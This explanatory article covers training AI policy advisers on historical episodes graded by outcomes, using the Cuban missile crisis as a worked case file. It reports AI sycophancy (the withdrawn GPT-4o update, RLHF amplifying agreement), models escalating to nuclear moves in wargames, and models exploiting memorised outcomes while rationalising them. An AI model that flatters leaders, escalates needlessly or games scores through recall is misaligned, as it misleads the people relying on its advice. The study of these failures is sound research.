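# Training AI policy advisers on historical decisions with known outcomes

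## What it means to train an adviser on past decisions

An AI policy adviser is a language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, that reads an account of a situation and recommends what a government should do. Developers can build one by training it on past crises or policy decisions, called episodes. For each episode, they show the model the information that the people in charge had on the decision date, the day they had to choose. They then ask the model for advice and grade that advice by what happened afterwards. If the training works, the model gives better advice on new decisions, whose results are not yet known.

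A common way to make a model helpful is to collect people's reactions to its answers and adjust it towards the answers they liked. Someone who rates advice on the spot can tell whether it is clear and sounds sensible, but whether it is good depends on its consequences, which in government can take years to appear. Training on past decisions addresses this weakness because their consequences are already known.

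OpenAI encountered this weakness in April 2025, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes acting together, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The results of the company's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before its release had liked it.

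Researchers use the term sycophancy for this habit of affirming whatever the user believes. It could do more damage in a head of government's office than in a private chat. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Leaders have particular trouble correcting for this because some of the people who contradict them do want their policies to fail, and because leaders gain confidence in their own judgment from the victories that bring them to high office.

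### Approval compared with outcomes

The most direct test of the two kinds of grade comes from shopping advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to help customers choose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. One version learned from ratings given as soon as the conversation ended, and the other from ratings given after the rater found out how the purchase had turned out, for example that a television bought for its 8K resolution did not have it. During training, a larger language model played the customer and simulated the consequences.

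Then 200 people tried the two chatbots. Right after the conversation, they rated the two about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the approval-trained version and 3.69 for the other. After they learned what they had bought, the approval-trained chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's barely changed, at 3.71. Liang and colleagues measured regret by letting buyers return the item, and found a regret rate of 64% for the approval-trained chatbot and 23% for the other. They also computed a "true utility" for each choice: 1 for the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that failed the customer's requirement. The approval-trained chatbot averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing, and the other averaged 0.43.

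Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the chatbot's influence on raters' predictions. A rater who has not seen the outcome has to predict it, and the advice shapes that prediction, so training rewards the chatbot for raising expectations. Showing the rater an outcome that does not depend on how the advice was worded removes this incentive. Their argument holds even when the simulated outcomes are somewhat inaccurate.

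History should offer even stronger protection against persuasive wording, since an adviser's phrasing can't change what the Soviet Union did in 1962. But that protection lasts only while the grade depends on what happened. A grader who judges how wise the advice looks in retrospect can again be persuaded by how it is written. The shopping task was also far easier to grade than policy, because a table listed which products met the requirement.

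### How a model learns from a score

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. A further stage adjusts it towards answers that people prefer or that score highly on some other measure.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its pre-training data contains no text, or almost none. A model with a 2025 cutoff has been trained on many accounts of how the Cuban missile crisis ended. Such prior exposure to outcomes is one of the main obstacles to the method.

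The scoring stage usually uses reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a grader or a formula scores it, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In an idealised version, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the score and β is the strength of the training.

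Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to work out when training on human approval (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. Weak training does so when answers that agree with a mistaken user score higher on average than answers that correct the user. Suppose β is 1, agreeing scores 1 and correcting scores 0. A model that agreed half the time before training will then agree 73% of the time. A model that agreed only 2% of the time will rise to about 5%, so training has little effect on a model that firmly knows the right answer. With strong training, comparing the averages can give the wrong prediction, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores may determine the result.

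Researchers disagree about how often real training meets this condition. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, on three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), people choose the more validating answer somewhat more often in preference data, but ties are common, and the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate.

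Sycophancy may affect users less than the worry about leaders suggests, although the evidence does not come from national leaders. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The model was measurably sycophantic, but its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings on average because it was also informative. Making the model more sycophantic weakened that benefit.

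So approval is probably not the main source of flattery, and a better argument for scoring on outcomes is that immediate approval contains little information about consequences. A model that already tends to agree when scoring begins will lose that habit only if agreeing sometimes lowers its score. Some cases in the training set therefore need a leader who has already stated a mistaken preference.

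### Scoring a forecast

The simplest outcome-based score for a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For example, an adviser could be asked to forecast, as of the evening of 22 October 1962, when President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, whether the Soviet Union would agree by the end of November to remove its missiles. An adviser who said 70% would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, because the Soviet Union agreed on 28 October. If it had refused, the same forecast would have scored 0.7² = 0.49.

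An adviser gets the best expected score, which is the lowest, by honestly stating the chance of an event. If the real chance is q and the adviser states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The adviser can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. When the real chance is 70%, an adviser who states 70% averages 0.21 and one who exaggerates to 90% averages 0.25.

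Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, turn scores of this sort into training. Their model makes four forecasts for each question, and the training program compares each one's score with the average of the four. Suppose the four forecasts for the missile question were 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.64, with an average of about 0.25. Training then makes the reasoning behind the first two more likely, leaves the third almost alone and pushes hard against the fourth. It favours 90% over 70% whether or not 90% was a sensible estimate that October. Only a large number of episodes can average out this kind of luck. (Turtel and colleagues train on a logarithmic score and report the Brier score alongside it. The logarithmic score punishes confident errors more heavily.)

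Good advice depends on both the probability of each outcome and how bad each possible mistake would be. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) separates the two for simple choices between two actions. If failing to act against a real threat is nine times as bad as acting against an imaginary one, a government should act whenever the probability of the threat exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Two advisers who agree on the probability can still recommend opposite actions because they weigh the mistakes differently. The outcome can show whose probabilities were better, but not how much weight the government should have given each mistake.

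### The steps in order

Applied to historical decisions, the method runs as follows.

1. Choose an episode. It needs a date, a person or body that had to decide, and consequences that somebody recorded.
2. Write the case file, the documents and summary that the model will see. Nothing learned after the decision date may enter it.
3. Keep the outcome from the model. Leaving it out of the case file is the easy part, since the model may remember it from pre-training.
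4. Obtain the advice. A recommendation with reasons is the minimum, and probabilities for specific events make it much easier to grade.
5. Grade the advice. The grade can be an outcome label, which depends on what happened, or a process score, which depends on how the adviser reached the recommendation. Historians' verdicts are another possible source, though historians often disagree.
6. Train the model on the grades by reinforcement learning, over many episodes.
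7. Test it on other episodes that played no part in the training.

Teachers have long trained people in a similar way. In the 1980s two Harvard professors, Ernest May and Richard Neustadt, wrote *Thinking in Time: The Uses of History for Decision Makers*, a book on how officials can reason from the past. They advise officials to separate what is known from what is unclear or presumed, and to list differences as well as similarities before trusting an analogy. Graham Allison and Niall Ferguson founded Harvard's Applied History Project in 2016 to build on that work. The project supports historians and policymakers who apply historical reasoning to current decisions, and it develops courses in the subject, according to the Belfer Center's *Applied History Project* (2026).

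Policy schools also teach by the case method, in which students read about a real decision and argue over what to do. The American armed forces use a stricter form, the decision-forcing case, in which the student takes the decision-maker's role and has to work through the problem before learning how it ended. The officer Patrick Holland describes this method in the Belfer Center's *A Martial Approach to Applied History*.

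When a class discusses the outcome of a past decision, the instructor can explain that the plan was sound but the weather was bad. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a numerical reward, so any allowance for bad weather has to be included in that number.

### What exists today

Published outcome-based training appears to use recent forecasting questions rather than archival policy decisions. Turtel and colleagues, for example, froze a collection of news articles at a given date, generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next, and had a separate language model with access to later news determine the answers. They discarded questions that this model could not resolve with confidence, which left 5,120 for training, with forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025. The test questions all came later. Every training event resolved after the forecasting model's training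 cutoff, so that model could not have read the result. The training improved its forecasts.

Some other projects train advisers on results, but for different clients. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) produces advisers that help other AI programs decide such things as what to search for and when to commit to an answer. In foreign policy, researchers have mostly tested models without training them. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) records how readily models recommend force or cooperation to different countries, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) similarly tests models on escalation, proliferation and arms control. Both measure a model's tendencies rather than whether its advice would have turned out well.

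People close to government have also made proposals. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants models to learn from peace treaties and diplomatic cables. In Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), he recalls a system that treated "deterrence in the Arctic" as a policing matter and produced speculation about arrests for throwing snowballs. CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council* suggests optimising a model on the archived conclusions of the council's meetings. In 2024 the US Army War College's journal, War Room, described an AI strategic adviser under development that would take account of historical context. Such material would teach a model the language of policy and what officials concluded, but unless someone adds the outcomes, the model would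 also learn the officials' mistakes.

As of December 2026, a limited search of research papers and the web found no published account of an adviser trained on historical policy episodes and graded by what followed, though a ministry or laboratory that had built one might not have announced it. The gap is understandable because these episodes take more work to prepare than forecasting questions based on news. News articles come with a publication date, software can write the questions, and most of the answers arrive within weeks. For a decision taken in 1962, somebody has to find the documents, establish who had read them by which day, and decide which consequences to count.

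## Choosing episodes and writing the case file

The decisions that come to mind first make a poor training set because they tend to be famous disasters, and an adviser trained mostly on those will learn that warnings usually come true. Many books cover Pearl Harbor and the invasion of Iraq, but a warning that an official read, doubted and rightly set aside may survive only in a single memo.

Training an adviser on cases from history books can make it overestimate the chance of attack, because historians are more likely to write about warnings that came true. Suppose a government receives 100 warnings of attack and 10 attacks follow. Historians write about all 10, but about only 10 of the 90 warnings that came to nothing. In a training set taken from their books, half the warnings come true, so the adviser learns to say 50%. On new warnings, its Brier score (lower is better) will average 0.25,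 compared with 0.09 for an adviser who always says 10%. A government that ought to mobilise only when the chance of attack exceeds 30% would then mobilise at every warning.

### The shortage of peaceful endings

The same imbalance may already have affected the language models developers start from. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), the wargaming specialist Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues had each of five models play eight invented countries over 14 turns. All five escalated at the start, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over a game.

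Schneider suggested a possible cause in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), a Politico article by Michael Hirsh. She argued that most scholarly writing on the strategy of war deals with escalation, and that the models imitate it. Few case studies explain why a war did not break out (the Cuban missile crisis is one of the exceptions), because "non-events are harder to study than events". But Schneider also told Hirsh that nobody really knows why the models behave this way, and the 2024 paper leaves the explanation for future experiments to test.

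The evidence so far doesn't settle whether Schneider's explanation is right. One of the five models, GPT-4-Base, had no training in safety or in following instructions, so its behaviour was closest to the raw text. Nuclear actions made up about 7% of its moves in the neutral scenario, and at most 0.2% for the other four. Schneider's explanation fits this result, but the lack of safety training fits it equally well. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) supports the hypothesis and adds a second source of bias: governments publicly overstate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in closed meetings whose records rarely reach a training corpus.

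League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, instead suspect that the escalation comes from the rules of the games. Their AI players kept finding ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, but launched nuclear weapons once one side was explicitly told to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran only three set-ups a few times each, and they acknowledge that this can't separate the two explanations. Models also don't escalate in every test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, eight recent models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation, and Google's Gemini chose not to escalate at all in 58% of its answers.

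Episodes that ended quietly belong in the training set because they are common, so a developer can include them without first knowing why the models behaved as they did in games.

### Drawing the sample

Training designers can choose episodes by first defining a class of decisions and then drawing from it without looking at the results.

1. Define the class by what officials could see at the time. "The US government receives a report that another state is preparing to attack or to deploy new weapons, and the president has to respond within a month" will do. "Intelligence failures" will not, because only the result makes a case a failure.
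2. List every member of the class that the sources allow, including near misses and the reports that came to nothing.
3. Draw episodes at random from the list, with the columns that record the outcome hidden. Fixed shares for each decade or region will keep the set varied.
4. Keep what comes up. Quiet episodes have thin records, and a developer who drops them for lack of paper will end up with the famous cases again. If a case really can't be built, note why.
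5. Let one person write the case file and another look up what happened. For a famous crisis this is useless, since everybody knows, and that is a reason to prefer obscure ones.

A developer who wants more wars than a random draw supplies can include them without harm, as long as the developer records the odds of selection. In the invented example, counting nine times each warning that was not followed by war restores the true rate of 10%.

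For international crises, most of the list already exists. Version 16 of the International Crisis Behavior Project's dataset covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. Its actor-level file is more useful here, because each of its 1,131 entries is a government that had to decide something. A government qualifies if its top leaders perceived a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a heightened probability of fighting. The definition relies on what leaders perceived at the time, so it doesn't depend on how the crisis ended. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (Keller, Yang and James, 2022) codes how decisions were made in every American case in the dataset, so working through a whole class of cases is feasible.

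Each crisis also comes with a narrative of about 500 words, according to CPASS's *International Crisis Behavior*. These narratives cover the whole crisis, so they can help with the outcome label but should stay out of the case file. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* drew on the same data for its scenarios, but its experts generalised each one until it no longer matched a particular historical case, so there is no outcome to grade against.

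Disputes that never became crises are missing from that file. Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, collected 86 of them from 1918 to 2015. In each, leaders saw a threat and a deadline but no heightened risk of fighting. Their method is worth copying. Two researchers independently searched the news for a given month, regardless of what that month was later remembered for. The team then debated the candidates and discarded about half of them at that first stage. The same period had 476 full crises. Iakhnis and James take the relative scarcity of near crises as a sign that their definition picks out finely balanced events, but it could also mean that quiet disputes got less news coverage.

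Another file on the crisis project's site marks 109 crises before 1995 in which one side believed it was in a crisis and its adversary did not. Overreactions may be easier to find there. For the nineteenth century, *Behavioral Correlates of War, 1816-1979* (Leng, 2006) has 45 crises, only some of which ended in war. None of these collections includes warnings that nobody acted on. To find those, a developer has to sample the warnings directly, for instance by taking every tenth item in a run of intelligence estimates.

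For American decisions, the main printed source of documents is *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's official documentary series. World History Commons' *The Foreign Relations of the United States Series* counts over 480 volumes since 1861. The volumes appear decades after the events; The Online Books Page's *Foreign Relations of the United States* gives the example of a 1992 volume on 1958 to 1960. They also show mainly what the US government saw, so an adviser trained on them will mostly have practised advising Americans.

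According to *Foreign Relations of the United States (FRUS), 1861-1960*, FRUS editors choose documents that illuminate how officials formed a policy and the "major aspects and repercussions of its execution". Nobody knew those repercussions on the date of the decision. The editors are more likely to print a memo that foresaw the trouble that came than one that foresaw some other trouble, so a model that reads only the printed selection will find the right warning unrealistically easy to spot. Where the archive is open, it is safer to include everything that reached the official's desk that day.

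### How the ending gets into the file

A case file can therefore give away the result even if it contains nothing written after the decision date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in tests that ask models to "forecast" events that have already happened.

Sometimes a model can infer the outcome from the question alone. In 2021 a forecaster could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If that question appears in a test run in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could yet have confirmed a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered just from knowing that they had already been resolved.

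Questions written from news reports leak their answers in a different way, because the news covers things that happen. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask beforehand. To measure the effect, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions that Dai, Teehan and Ren had generated from daily news, without giving it any articles to read. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A developer can run the same check on a historical set by training a small, old model on the questions without the case files.

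Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if somebody might plausibly have asked it at the time and every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. Adding altered versions of a question with the opposite answer helps, though they found that many of the altered questions were still oddly specific. A simpler safeguard for historical episodes is to write one list of questions for the whole class and use it for every episode. If the only question about Cuba is whether Moscow would agree to remove its missiles, the model can guess from the question that it did. The model can infer much less if it also has to say whether either side would open fire within 30 days, and gets the same question about dozens of forgotten border disputes.

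The level of detail can also give away where the trouble was, as when a file has forty pages on one island and one paragraph on the rest of the world. Keeping all files the same length helps, as does including some of the other business the decision-maker had to deal with that day.

Developers who let a model search for its own background material also can't rely on search engines' date filters to exclude later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to the years before 2020, and the top results concerned American politics, although the date had no special meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 brought up the city's Institute of Virology. A page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Website owners edit old pages without changing the date, and search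 engines use later data to rank even pages that are genuinely old.

Filtering out pages that obviously mention later events removes only some of the hindsight from search results. A more robust approach is to search a closed collection of reliably dated documents, using either simple word-matching or an older search model. The results will probably be worse, but they will not depend on later knowledge.

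Archives have the same problem. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16* looks like a record from 1962, but it consists of notes handwritten in 1976 and typed in 1993. The CIA's *Part II*, a list of papers on the missile crisis, includes a memorandum on how officials first learned of the missiles. The memorandum is dated 27 October, by which time its writer knew much more. Each document therefore needs both the date it was written and the date the decision-maker received it. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, but Kennedy did not hear of them until the morning of the 16th.

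### Kennedy's advisers on 16 October 1962

That Tuesday makes a good worked example because the record is so full. Kennedy taped his meetings, and the typescript in the JFK Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) covers both of that day's sessions. The library also has the FRUS version of the morning session online, but that version omits the seven and a half pages an adviser would need most, in which analysts explain the photographs. Alpha History reproduces the wording of the CIA's first memorandum.

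The case below is set at 6 p.m., half an hour before the second meeting. Its first three headings are Neustadt and May's.

> It is 6 p.m. in Washington on Tuesday 16 October 1962. You advise the President, who meets his senior officials again at 6.30. **Known:** On Sunday a U-2 photographed two sites about 50 nautical miles west-southwest of Havana. They appear to contain Soviet medium-range ballistic missiles in the early stages of deployment. The first site has 29 tents and 75 vehicles. On 12 September Moscow said its military equipment in Cuba was only for defence. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, is due to see the President on Thursday. **Unclear:** We do not know when the missiles will be ready to fire, where their nuclear warheads are and who controls them, or what the Cuban air force could do to the American coast. Nor do we know why Moscow has taken this risk. The CIA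 director thinks Khrushchev may want Americans to learn to live under such missiles, as Russians live under American ones in places like Turkey. Others suspect a link to Berlin. **Presumed:** The warheads are probably in Cuba already. The Soviet personnel there are a few thousand technicians and advisers. An air strike would miss some of the missiles. The secret will hold for about a week. **Views so far:** The Secretary of Defense wants any air strike to come before the missiles are ready, and to include airfields and aircraft. He expects perhaps two or three thousand Cuban casualties. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs wants complete surprise, with a naval blockade to stop further deliveries. The Secretary of State sees two broad courses, a quick strike or a warning to Khrushchev and the allies. The Treasury Secretary thinks a quick strike is less likely to provoke a Soviet response. This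 morning the President said that the missiles, at least, would have to be taken out, and left open a wider strike and an invasion. **Your task:** Recommend a course of action, with reasons. Give the probability that each of these will happen within 30 days: American forces attack Cuba; American and Soviet forces exchange fire anywhere; the Soviet Union acts against West Berlin; either government publicly gives up a demand it has made.

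The file does not list options, because a list that offered "blockade" as a separate choice would point to the course Kennedy took. In the published part of the morning transcript, a blockade comes up as an addition to an air strike, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk's slower course explicitly stops short of a forcible blockade. An adviser who thinks of a separate blockade unprompted deserves credit for it. The case also tests whether the adviser will contradict a leader who has stated his preference early.

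Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the meeting it was conceivable, though not likely, that the warheads had yet to reach Cuba. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the missiles might in that sense be a bluff, but pointed out that nobody could prove it. The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* reported no positive evidence of warheads there but advised assuming that they could be present.

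Soviet sources later showed that warheads for the medium-range missiles had arrived early in October. The other surprises were worse. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) lists three intelligence misses: the Soviet troops, the nuclear torpedoes and the tactical nuclear weapons. Historians now put the Soviet force at about 42,000, while American estimates that October were around 10,000 or lower. Americans learned only at a conference in Havana in 1992 that the island had held short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. These facts matter a great deal to anyone grading advice to invade, but they should not be added to the case file with hindsight, even as doubts. "Whether Soviet troops have battlefield nuclear weapons" belongs under "unclear" only if somebody had raised the question by that evening.

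The same rule applies to mistakes. The preface to the CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* warns that officials wrote many of its documents in haste and made errors. Any error that was in front of the president should stay in the file, with the correction kept elsewhere for the graders.

Most leaks come from the summary, because its writer has read the histories. These phrases are all common in accounts of the crisis.

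| Phrase | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| "The Cuban missile crisis" | The event became famous, and people remember it as a crisis rather than a war |
| "Thirteen days" or "16–28 October" | It was over within two weeks |
| "ExComm" | Kennedy formally set up this committee on 22 October, so the crisis lasted at least that long |
| "The quarantine" | The option he chose, under the name he gave it |
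| "The closest the world came to nuclear war" | There was no nuclear war |
| "Khrushchev's miscalculation" | The Soviet plan failed |

Even a page about a single day can reveal what happened later. JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962* has the heading "Thirteen Days – October 16-28, 1962". Memoirs are also a poor source for what people believed. The page quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that the intelligence community had become convinced that Russia was placing "missiles and atomic weapons" in Cuba, which is more than McNamara was prepared to say at the meeting.

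Praise for the decision-makers can also reveal the outcome. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) retells the episode as the great success story of Neustadt and May's book and dwells on how carefully Kennedy's group tested its historical analogies. (The political scientist David Welch has disputed how other researchers scored the group's decision-making.) A summary based on an account like that will probably give most space to the people who turned out to be right. It may also devote a paragraph to the American missiles in Turkey, since Kennedy later secretly agreed to remove them. The published part of the morning discussion covers the missiles in a few lines, so the case file gives them half a sentence. A model may still recognise Cuba in October 1962, and preventing that would require a disguised case.

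### Several decision dates

One episode can supply several cases, each with its own file. The Stoneham Public Library catalogue entry for a book of Kennedy's transcripts lists his recorded meetings by day and hour, and each is a possible decision date. On 4 September, Kennedy met advisers about Soviet arms shipments to Cuba, six weeks before anyone had a photograph of a missile site. The question then was how seriously to take a warning. In his 17 October paper *Memorandum for Discussion*, CIA director McCone (1962) states that he had predicted the missiles in at least a dozen reports since early August. A September file needs the reports he had written by then and the assessments that disagreed with them. It can't use the memorandum, because McCone wrote it after he knew he had been right.

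The National Security Council meeting on the afternoon of 20 October opened with twenty minutes on photographs that now showed intermediate-range missile sites as well as medium-range ones (JFK: The Last Speech, *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting*, 2026). An update from around 22 October, published by the State Department, lists 33 missiles and 23 launchers. Another State Department document, based on flights on 27 October, puts all 24 medium-range launchers at full readiness. A case file for a meeting on the 27th should leave out the later document unless there is evidence that the analysts had reported before the meeting.

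Good advice may change with the evidence. On 16 October McNamara said he would strongly urge against an air attack if he saw a warhead beside a launcher that could fire it. By his reasoning, a strike that was defensible that day was far more dangerous eleven days later, when most of the launchers were ready and nobody knew where the warheads were. A model trained on only one of these dates could learn "strike" or "don't strike" as the answer for Cuba. Training it on several dates requires it to account for what changed between them.

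Cases from the same episode are not independent, however. They share an ending, and each later file reveals part of the answer to the previous case. For example, a file for 20 October shows that the United States had not bombed Cuba on the 17th. All the cases from an episode therefore have to go together into either the training set or the test set.

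## Measuring what the model already knows about the outcome

Editing can keep the outcome out of a case file, but it can't remove what the model learned in pre-training. Foreknowledge is what the model knows about events after the decision date. Research papers usually call it temporal leakage or lookahead bias. It can include the outcome, later evidence, or the generally accepted judgment of the decision.

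In the Cuban case, the outcome is that Moscow agreed to remove its missiles. The later evidence includes the true size of the Soviet force and its short-range nuclear weapons. The verdict, repeated in most popular accounts, is that Kennedy was wise to prefer a blockade to an air strike. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) distinguishes answer leakage, where the model has memorised the outcome, from evidence leakage, where it has absorbed later information that correlates with the outcome. The paper deals with forecasts, so it doesn't cover verdicts. But *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) points out that models also absorb narratives written in retrospect, and narratives about famous decisions usually pass judgment on them.

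Writers' verdict on a decision can shape a model's advice even when the model has no memory of the outcome. Suppose a model gives sensible probabilities for every question about October 1962, and has retained only that writers admire presidents who begin with a blockade. Its forecasts would pass any test for leakage, but it would still recommend what Kennedy did, without having to work out the choice. A grader who shares the writers' view would give that recommendation full marks.

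### How much a partial memory is worth

For forecasts, the effect of foreknowledge on the score has a simple formula. Zhang and Stadie start from the honest forecast, the probability the model would give if it used only legitimate information. Call this p, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. They assume that foreknowledge pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way from p to y:

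forecast = (1 − w)p + wy

Subtracting y from both sides shows that the remaining error is (1 − w)(p − y). The Brier score is the square of that error, or (1 − w)²b0, where b0 = (p − y)² is the honest Brier score. The improvement due to foreknowledge is therefore

b0 − (1 − w)²b0 = b0·w(2 − w)

Take an event that happened and to which an honest forecaster would have given a probability of 0.30.

| Pull towards the truth (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
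|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Because the score squares the error, a model that moves its forecast halfway to the true outcome gets three quarters of the improvement that a perfect forecast would bring. A developer who looks for suspicious forecasts of 99% will miss most of the problem, since prior information about the outcome can also produce a forecast of 65%, which looks like a reasonable estimate.

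Leakage is largest when both parts of the formula are large. If everyone expected the event and the honest forecast was 0.95, then b0 is only 0.0025 and even perfect recall gains almost nothing. If the honest forecast was 0.10, perfect recall gains 0.81. The pull w tends to be larger for events that many people wrote about. Both parts are usually large for famous crises, because they surprised governments and many people wrote about them afterward.

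Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by adding the leakage themselves. They trained two copies of one model further on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), except that one copy's text included news-style documents stating how forecasting questions had turned out, and the other's had the same documents with the outcomes removed. They varied the number of documents per question across 988 questions. With no documents, the two copies scored about the same. One document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, 16 improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. At 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

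The formula predicted these gains fairly well, but it overestimated them on the hardest questions, where the pull was much weaker. A few dozen documents apparently were not enough to fully shift the model's predictions toward outcomes it had given a very low probability. The shortfall may be smaller for famous crises, which have had far more coverage, but the experiment did not test this.

The formula also doesn't account for false memories. If the model in the table wrongly recalls that the event never happened and forecasts 0.05, it scores 0.9025, much worse than the 0.49 for its honest forecast. False recall is a real risk with policy episodes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested each model's recall of 100 past events from the prediction market Kalshi and found that recall of politics was low and often mistaken. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that models' forecasts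 disagreed with market prices mainly because of confident false recall, rather than missing recall. Recall can therefore make an adviser look worse than it is when the episodes are obscure, and better than it is when they are famous.

### What reinforcement learning does with recall

Foreknowledge of the outcome only distorts the result of a test, but during training it can change the adviser itself. The Brier score rewards a forecaster for using all the information it has, so a model that has already learned the outcome scores best by making a near-certain forecast.

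Suppose the training program compares four forecasts of the event in the table, as in Turtel and colleagues' method. Three come from honest reasoning and are 0.30, and one draws on a vague memory of the outcome and is 0.65. Their average Brier score is about 0.40. The honest forecasts each score 0.09 worse than the average, and the one that used memory scores 0.28 better. Training then reinforces whatever produced that forecast, including the habit of searching memory for the outcome.

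By the same arithmetic, the model learns very little from an episode it remembers perfectly, because all four forecasts score close to zero and the program has no differences to learn from. Half-remembered episodes do more harm, because the model recalls the outcome in some attempts but not in others.

No published experiment appears to have shown this with historical policy decisions, so it remains an inference, but experiments on factual questions support it. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models to answer such questions without showing any reasoning, rewarding only correct answers. On test questions about facts that did not appear in the training, accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. The models had mostly become better at retrieving facts they already knew, rather than learning new ones. *Improving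 Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gain for a model that reasons before answering, and the gain carried over to question sets the model had not trained on.

In a more worrying example from mathematics, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in a well-known test set. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, but for none in a newer set. Rewarding the model at random raised its score on the well-known problems. Part of that rise came from adapting to the answer format, but Wu and colleagues attribute the main effect to retrieval of memorised answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, only correct rewards reliably improved its score. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*,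 traced the retrieval to particular layers of the same model and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting neurons there.

So reinforcement learning can teach real skill when the model has no outcome to remember, but when it does, a rising training score doesn't show whether the model has learned that skill or is learning to rely on recall. Its written reasoning may not show this either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that telling a model to ignore later knowledge does not work, and that models that have memorised an outcome produce reasoning that rationalises it after the fact. Training would then reward the model for arguing convincingly for an answer it already had. On a new decision, where there is no outcome to recall, a model trained this way might produce a false memory of one.

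Some recall is useful, since an adviser in October 1962 should remember the Suez crisis of 1956. But the score can't distinguish memories of events before the decision date from memories of events after it.

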